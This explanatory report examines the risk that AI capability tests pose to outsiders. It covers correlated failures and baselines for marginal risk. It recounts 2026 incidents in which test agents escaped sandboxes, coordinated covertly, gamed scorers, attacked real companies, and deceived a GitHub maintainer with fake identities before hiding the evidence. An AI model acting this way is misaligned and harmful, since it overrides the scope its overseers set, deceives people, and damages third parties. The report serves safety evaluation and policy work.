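Even when a tester has good evidence that one test is very safe, many such tests can together be dangerous. Suppose each test has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious event, and testers around the world run 500 independent tests. The chance that none causes an event is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one event is about 39%. With 40 tests, roughly the number that CAISI had completed by May 2026, it would be about 4%.

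If the baseline is one expected event, each of the 500 testers can truthfully say that their test adds 0.1% to it. Together, the tests add half an event, or 50% of the baseline. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same problem in public use of AI, where one interaction may have a tiny chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one does so during the year is much higher. A regulator who judges each test only by its own share could approve all 500.

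Real tests differ in how dangerous they are. The chance that at least one test causes an event is 1 minus the product of each test's chance of not causing one. A single test with a 20% chance of causing an event is riskier than 200 tests with a 0.1% chance each, which together have about an 18% chance. So it may be more useful to make the few most dangerous tests safer than to make every test slightly safer.

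### When runs are not independent

Both calculations assume that one run does not affect the others and that the runs share no weakness. This is often false for AI agents, because many runs may use the same model, sandbox and network settings. Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had given a model in its tests real internet access, and any run with the same configuration would have the same problem.

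Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, 2026) had one AI agent hand its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If two agents each failed 10% of the time independently, that figure would be about 5%. The handover could explain some of this link, since a bad start makes the second agent's job harder. But the link weakened when the researchers replaced the second agent with a different model, so shared weaknesses probably explain part of it.

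A clean record is less informative when runs share weaknesses. Suppose the institute does its 300 runs in ten batches of 30, rebuilds the sandbox for each batch, and expects any fault to affect either every run in a batch or none. It then has ten independent trials rather than 300. If all ten are clean, the upper bound on the probability of a fault is about 26% per batch.

Failures that occur together do not necessarily change the expected harm. In the invented example, 1,000 independent runs have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one break-in. If the runs all succeed or fail together, there is a 0.01% chance of 1,000 break-ins and otherwise there are none. The expected number of break-ins is 0.1 in both cases. Similarly, the 39% chance for 500 tests would be lower if the tests tended to fail together, but a failure would then be much worse.

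Communication between agents is more serious because it can raise the expected harm itself. Suppose each of 1,000 isolated agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. On average, one gets out. If the agents can talk and all of them use the first way out that anyone finds, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out, which raises the average to about 630. The average also grows much faster than the number of agents, from about 0.1 escapes with ten connected agents to about 9.5 with 100.

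Something similar happened in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents meant to be isolated had discovered one another through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged messages through it, so hundreds of agents could use what one had found. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack quickly joined in. The investigators also thought the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing such agents one at a time would have underestimated the chance of harm per run, and probably the size of the harm too.

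If a tester cannot be sure that the agents are isolated from one another, it is safer to estimate the chance and size of harm for the whole test rather than for each run. The tester then has much less experience to rely on, because ten tests without harm, each with 1,000 agents, count as ten trials instead of 10,000.

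## Tests that reached real people and companies in 2026

Until 2026, testers had very few real accidents to compare with their estimates of the risk to outsiders. Then, between 21 July and 9 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described hacking tests in which AI agents had attacked people and companies with no connection to the tests. All were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data called the flag. Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders. They did so to try to get the flag, or to get credit for it.

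### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, though they could fetch software from a package store on OpenAI's research network. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in the second week of July.

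Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach outside the sandbox. Some agents discovered unknown flaws in the store and used them to get onto the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and from 11 to 13 July they worked their way into the company's production systems.

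Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and the safety group Redwood Research, counted about 700 attackers among the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards.

The two accounts differ on why hundreds of agents attacked the company. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get around it. The agents had already found a way to produce the right flags, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

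The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer of another company was running in the cloud. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that they compromised accounts on four online services besides Hugging Face.

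OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI took the store offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, as a customer that might be affected, contacted the company. On 20 July, while investigating another alert, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

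Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates they could study. Their remit excluded the earlier episodes in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not question the internal model because OpenAI had locked it away.

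The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. To check how complete their data were, they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The figure of 700 is therefore probably about right for this attack, but it does not measure how often OpenAI's agents do such things. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

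### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, and in four of them the model attacked the same company. A partner firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts described the tests to the models as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open.

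In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the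 year 2026.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally broke its own target, then tried and failed eight times to quit the exercise. It then broke into a stranger's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information. After finding this incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

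Nobody noticed any of these attacks while they were happening. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, and the two companies it had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. The harm was smaller than at Hugging Face, but the research model was the only one that stopped because it recognised its target was real.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Future tests would therefore be riskier than if the open connection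 were the whole problem, because any hole in the sandbox is much more dangerous if a model tends to find justifications for attacking whatever it can reach.

METR agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. AISI is also giving METR access to AISI's own transcripts for a separate review. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either review.

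### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in total, to compare a new network with one it had used before. Unlike Anthropic, it had opened the internet connection on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

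In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It looked up the project's maintainers, submitted the code and invented several identities to press one of them to accept it. Thubron writes that it signed one of its bug reports in Danish to be more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It left instructions for other agents on how to use its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

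The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of another piece of code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. It stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. The monitoring that caught it was set up for general security rather than for watching the test.

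In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Some agents went beyond it even with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain their behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear beforehand that a model with safety training would need to be told.

Other organisations were also affected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

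The table sets out the conditions of the three main cases. "Misuse filters" are the classifiers that normally block requests for help with hacking.

| Test and model | Who can use the model | Safeguards off | Internet access | Who noticed | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal research model | A few OpenAI staff | Misuse filters, product instructions, automatic review of actions | Not intended; agents broke out | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Servers compromised, credentials and private code taken |
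| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | The public, with safeguards | Same | Same | Same | Small part in the same attack |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | The public, with safeguards | Misuse filters and monitoring | Not intended; left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later search | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | Same | Same | Same | Malicious package on 15 systems, one company's database entered |
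| Anthropic: internal research model | Anthropic staff | Same | Same | Same | One company's application compromised |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Nobody outside; later version public | Same | Same | Same, in a second search | Machine taken over, one person's data viewed |
| AISI: Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | Misuse filters | Intended | AISI, from unusual traffic | Attempted attack and deception; no lasting harm found |
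| AISI: GPT-5.6 Sol | The public, with safeguards | Misuse filters | Intended | AISI, in its review of the runs | None found |

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The accident rates in these cases don't show how dangerous the tests were relative to each other. AISI had problems in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That is nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first report, which was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. About 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents attacked Hugging Face, which is somewhere between 1% and 4%.

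One reason is that the totals include different kinds of run. All of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic counted runs in which it believed a model could have got access, although most of its hacking tests have no connection. It also left out some runs that did have a connection, including the run behind the January incident. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 of the runs it counted had been online, the rate among them would have been 6 in 1,000.

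The organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action against outsiders that went beyond the test, including failed attempts. The most serious attempts AISI counted all failed, so its rate might be zero by Anthropic's standard.

Many of the events were also connected. AISI says its 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what it left behind. Four of Anthropic's six runs went wrong because of the same unlucky choice of company name. OpenAI's 700 attackers shared a message board. Counting one to four accidents for each organisation would be more accurate, but nobody knows how many independent chances there were for an accident to happen.

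AISI's overall rate also depends heavily on which models it tested. Nine of its ten problem runs came from Mythos 5, or about 21% of that model's 43 runs. The tenth came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, for a rate of about 3%. The other five models had no problem runs in 44 runs between them.

The tasks differed in ways that probably affected the results. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board, and Anthropic's problem runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. A short test with solvable tasks might give the same model much less reason to look for a way around the rules.

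We know about these tests because something went wrong. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. Other testers may have equally clean records they never published, or accidents they never found. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests, so The Next Web sees a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent failures by models. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it does not explain why they went on attacking.

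The numbers can still rule out some very optimistic estimates. If a tester in early July had estimated that Mythos 5 had a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of acting against outsiders in a test like AISI's, the tester would have expected 0.004 such runs out of 43. AISI had nine. Even if all nine came from a single piece of bad luck, 1 in 10,000 was almost certainly too low. The chance of serious harm was lower than the chance of an attempt, because outsiders and their security systems stopped most attempts.

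### What happened when researchers replayed the attacks

After the incidents, AISI and Anthropic investigated how much the models' behaviour depended on what the models knew. Both restarted models from points in the recorded runs, changed the information available to them, and watched what they did next. In AISI's replays, another AI system simulated the internet, so the models could not reach anyone.

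Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted its malicious code. A model on a long task periodically receives a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers edited this summary to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With up to 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

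The instruction therefore had a large effect, while the evidence alone had none. Plain rules about who is off limits seem well worth including in a test. But a model that breaks the rule 12% of the time would still be very dangerous with a real internet connection.

The researchers also asked the models directly about the situation. With about four or more edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five other models showed the same gap between their answers and their behaviour, though for some of them the gap shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

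Mythos 5 had some very poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. For example, it often inferred that an AI system must be playing the maintainer because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the bad arguments all supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. They call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

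Anthropic's replay of the AISI case, published on the same day in October, had similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. In September, Anthropic had recreated elements of its own incidents in a simulated test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in that test, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

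The September experiments also weakened one of Anthropic's more hopeful findings from July, when it reported that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from parts of the transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, however, attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

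To test whether the behaviour was common beyond these cases, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 new scenarios. In each, they gave a model a hacking task with a clear target and a history of failed attempts, then recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody other than the target. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did so.

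These percentages can't be used as the chance of harm per run in a real test, because the replays started when an attack was already under way and the new scenarios started after the model had apparently run out of legitimate options. Most real runs never reach either point. AISI also simulated the outsiders, so its results don't measure how often a real person would have fallen for the attack.

The models may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment, which might explain their low rates. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of its runs, so its result is easier to trust. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more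 time.

Even the zeros are uncertain. Opus 5.5's came from 300 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% per run. The true bound is probably higher, because those runs were three repetitions of the same 100 scenarios.

### How the 2023 argument fares

When ARC tested GPT-4, it could argue that the public would soon have the model whatever ARC did. That argument was much weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the attackers were copies of a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anthropic's incidents happened in its regular pre-release tests, so any comparison with public use had to rely on future use, which Anthropic controlled. AISI had the best claim to an independent baseline, because selected organisations already had access to Mythos 5 and AISI did not decide which ones.

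The claim that a test adds little risk also looks weaker for these tests than for ARC's. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products instead of the lighter instructions used in research. The reduction may be smaller in other conditions, but the task was the same with both set-ups, so the difference came from the set-up.

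OpenAI's result does not include the effect of the product's misuse filters, which might have stopped many of the tasks from reaching the model. Ordinary users also rarely ask for a working attack. Both facts suggest the gap between a test run and an ordinary use is larger than 100-fold.

Anthropic also found that the filters on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is less reassuring about Mythos 5, which, according to iTnews, selected customers receive without those filters. AISI says that nobody can buy the exact configurations it tested, but the tests may well be closer to how those customers use the model than to how the public uses Fable 5.

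Total risk depends on the number of runs as well as the risk per run. Suppose a test run is 100 times as likely to lead to an attack on outsiders as the same task in a public product. A test with 1,000 runs then carries as much risk as 100,000 public attempts, and the public may make more attempts than that. A test with 30,000 agents would match three million public attempts. OpenAI's test was large enough to lose much of the advantage that tests usually have from involving few runs.

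ARC had watched GPT-4 step by step, but nobody watched these agents that way, although they were far more capable and ran for many hours. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable trade-off for earlier generations of models, and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The original judgement may have been right, because a model that cannot carry out a long deception is much less dangerous with an internet connection than one that can. AISI's experience supports Christiano's warning about more intelligent models, and shows how easily a decision that was sound for one model can stay in force for later ones.

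There is a good case for these tests, though, because they revealed something earlier checks had missed. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. AISI had not seen a model target a real person with social engineering before. Without the tests, the same behaviour might have appeared first at an organisation with access to Mythos 5, which might have had nobody to stop the runs within an hour.

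People also acted on what they learned. OpenAI shut down the research model and told the maker of the package store about its flaws, which other users of the software needed to know about. Anthropic added the missing kind of exercise to its pre-release tests, and AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access. The tests did not guarantee these responses. OpenAI had the first signs in May, but they didn't help until somebody understood them.

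Part of the benefit was also unplanned. The tests' designers set out to measure hacking skill, and learned about the models' willingness to attack strangers because the tests went wrong. ExploitGym may even have measured hacking skill less well, since many of its agents spent their time trying to cheat. AISI later saw attacks in 60% of Mythos 5's runs in a simulation that put no one at risk, which suggests that a simulation could have revealed the same tendency. But AISI's researchers knew which situations to simulate only because the real attack had already happened.

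## Which baseline to compare with

A tester who is free to choose the baseline can make the risk of almost any test look small. Each organisation whose tests reached outsiders in 2026 could have described the background risk in several ways. AISI, for example, could have pointed to the selected organisations that already used Mythos 5, to all the AI systems available to criminals, or to hacking done without AI.

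### Five baselines for one test

Suppose an institute tests a new version of a public chatbot a month before the company plans to release it. As in the earlier invented example, the test has 1,000 runs and adds 0.1 expected break-ins. The institute forbids any test that adds more than 5% to the background risk. With invented figures for the background, the rule gives these results:

| What counts as background | Expected break-ins a year | Share | Result |
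|---|---|---|---|
| The same product in ordinary use (the current version) | 1 | 10% | Forbidden |
| The planned release of the new version | 5 | 2% | Allowed |
| All AI systems now available | 500 | 0.02% | Allowed |
| The risks of ordinary life (all break-ins, with or without AI) | 100,000 | 0.0001% | Allowed |
| A world in which nobody takes the risk | 0 | None | Forbidden |

The last row has no share because its baseline risk is zero, and added risk can't be expressed as a percentage of zero. A limit of 5% of zero is also zero, so the rule forbids any test that adds any risk.

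All the baselines in the table except one describe what will probably happen without the test, and they differ in how much they include. The exception is the world in which nobody takes the risk. People use this baseline to judge a choice, as when they say that a speeding driver endangers others even if the road is full of other speeding drivers. It is not a forecast, since nobody expects AI companies to stop releasing models because one institute cancels a test.

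None of these baselines is wrong in itself. An insurer who wants to know whether claims will rise next year should count all break-ins, and is right to ignore the test. But the institute wants to know whether its own conduct is careful enough, and it can learn very little about that from the amount of ordinary crime, since even a burglar could truthfully say that one burglary hardly changes the national crime rate.

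The claim that a test adds little risk is most convincing when it holds for a narrow baseline, such as the use of the same product. If it holds only when the tester counts all crime, the tester should say so. Choosing the baseline before calculating the test's share of the risk also helps, because otherwise the tester may keep widening the baseline until the share is small enough to justify the test.

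### The period and the people exposed

Even with the same source of background risk, the percentage that the test adds depends on the period used for comparison. The current chatbot is expected to cause one break-in a year, or about 0.02 a week, so the test adds about 520% to a week's background risk, 10% to a year's and 1% to ten years'.

A fair comparison covers the same period for testing and for public use. If the institute runs one such test a year, it can compare that test with a year of public use. If it runs one every week, it adds 5.2 expected break-ins a year and should compare all of them with the one expected from the chatbot. A tester who compares a single test with a decade of public use leaves out every other test in that decade.

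The population matters in the same way. Suppose the 100,000 break-ins in the table are spread over 5 million companies, so each has a 2% chance of a break-in during the year. If the test's risk were spread evenly too, each company's chance would barely change. But the risk may fall mostly on one company, as it did when the fictional target in one of Anthropic's tests had the same name as a real company's website. If all of the risk fell on one company, its chance of a break-in would rise from 2% to about 12%.

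For that company, the test adds 500% to the background. For an industry of 1,000 similar companies it adds 0.5%, and for all 5 million it adds 0.0001%. The average is the right figure for total harm, but it can hide a large risk to the few people who are most exposed. The institute should at least look for them before the test, for instance by checking whether a real person has the target's name.

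### When a bad result could stop the release

Using the planned release as the baseline for a test that takes place before it creates a dilemma. If a bad result would stop the release, the tester cannot treat the harm from the release as fixed, because it might not happen. If a bad result would not stop the release, the harm is fixed, but the test seems to achieve little.

The tester can reply that the test should be compared with what happens without it, which is that the release goes ahead. It is consistent to say that the company will release the model if nobody tests it and may not if somebody does. In the invented example, the release is expected to cause five break-ins in its first year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test leads the company to cancel the release. The expected total with the test is then 0.1 from the test plus 4.5 from the release, or 4.6 instead of 5. The test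 reduces the total as long as the chance of cancellation is above 2%.

This reply is sound for an outside tester who has good reason to think the company would release the model untested. It works less well for the company, which could make the test look safer by planning a more reckless release. If the company would otherwise have released the model with no filters and caused 50 break-ins, the same test would add only 0.2% to the baseline. The company also has options that the comparison leaves out, such as not releasing the model or testing it on a network with no outside connection.

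The release may also be cancelled for an unrelated reason, for example because the model costs too much to run. Since the test comes before the release, the outsiders will already have borne the test's risk, with no release to compare it with.

A test can be useful without stopping a release, so the other side of the dilemma is also too simple. If the result had a 20% chance of leading to a filter that halves the harm, the test would prevent 0.5 break-ins in expectation, the same as if it had a 10% chance of getting the release cancelled.

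OpenAI's tests of Astra in August 2026 had this kind of effect. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after early results OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

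The tests could matter even if OpenAI didn't abandon Astra, because their results changed the safeguards. This also meant that nobody could have known beforehand how much risk the release would create. A tester who wanted to use the release as a baseline would have had to estimate the harm from the version that OpenAI would have released without the tests.

A model that is already public partly avoids these problems. People are using it now, so the tester can study actual misuse instead of predicting it. Although the test cannot change past harm, it may affect future harm, because the company may still improve the filters or withdraw the model in response to the result.

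The baseline is most certain when the model's weights are public, because nobody can then withdraw the model. But this also means the test can do less good.

### Marginal risk in AI policy

AI companies and regulators make similar comparisons when deciding whether to release a model, often under the name "marginal risk". The term became prominent in the debate about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it as the additional risk to society from such models compared with closed models, existing technologies or another relevant reference point. Some of the same researchers had suggested the comparison in an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

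For example, a language model may give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. If a web search gives the same information, the model may add little to the danger. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for such an assessment:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
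4. Present evidence of the additional risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools. The models added considerable risk in the production of fake sexual images of real people, because users could easily retrain a model to depict a particular person.

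Marginal risk is the amount of risk a test adds, not its share of the background risk. Calling the marginal risk "low" because it is a small percentage of the background risk confuses the two.

Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines. For example, one could compare a model's open release with a restricted release of the same model, which requires asking how well the restrictions would work. But they did not offer their method as a complete way to decide on a release. It does not weigh the risks against the benefits, and it covers only the kinds of harm people have already thought of.

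#### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm for models that reach "High" or "Critical" levels of capability. An April 2025 section on marginal risk lets OpenAI lower these requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

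A company can also take a rival's conduct into account without formally changing its requirements. For example, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals. The reasoning is understandable, since a strict filter prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the rule compares OpenAI with its least careful rival, so if that rival weakens its safeguards further, OpenAI may weaken its own too. The condition about overall risk limits this only if OpenAI applies it strictly, because each small change may seem to add no meaningful risk.

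The framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a new version, but the company does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar view of competition. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise because it thinks that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the world could become less safe.

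Anthropic now describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It may rely partly on this argument even when it considers the whole industry's risk high. It must then explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', what role the comparison played, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing it.

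If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the policy requires it to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release if necessary. This makes sense, because a company with no close rival can hardly argue that others will create the same danger anyway.

Much depends on the word "unavoidably", because Anthropic cannot stop its competitors but may influence them, for example by releasing a model that they then hurry to match. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises a related concern that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to make promises that a company won't keep.

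#### The EU code

Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code for AI commit to going ahead with a model only if they determine that its own systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. They cannot meet this commitment by showing that a riskier model exists elsewhere.

The code does use comparisons for some lesser questions. It does not require a company to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is one of the better arguments from existing risk, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The argument would not apply to a tester who had retrained a weak model to be exceptionally good at one kind of attack.

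A company may also skip some requirements, such as outside testing, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about it to make the comparison. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the requirements it skipped. So the company can compare its model only with one there is some reason to consider safe, whereas OpenAI's clause about rivals applies when the other model is poorly protected.

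### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both an absolute level and a marginal comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Once the weights were public, anyone could retrain the models to remove their safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

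They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, put mistakes into laboratory instructions, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

They compared the results with two baselines. One was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The other baseline was a group of models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

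The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

The choice of baseline therefore affected the answer. The retrained model offered almost nothing new compared with o3, but it was generally the most capable downloadable model in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports, however, that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

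The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look too dangerous by comparison, because the researchers did not retrain the other models in the same way. But they acknowledged that they might not have found the best way to make gpt-oss dangerous, because their training data were limited and they gave it fairly simple tools. The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. Even with the same score, o3 and gpt-oss can carry different risks, because OpenAI can monitor and block people who use o3 but not people who have downloaded gpt-oss.

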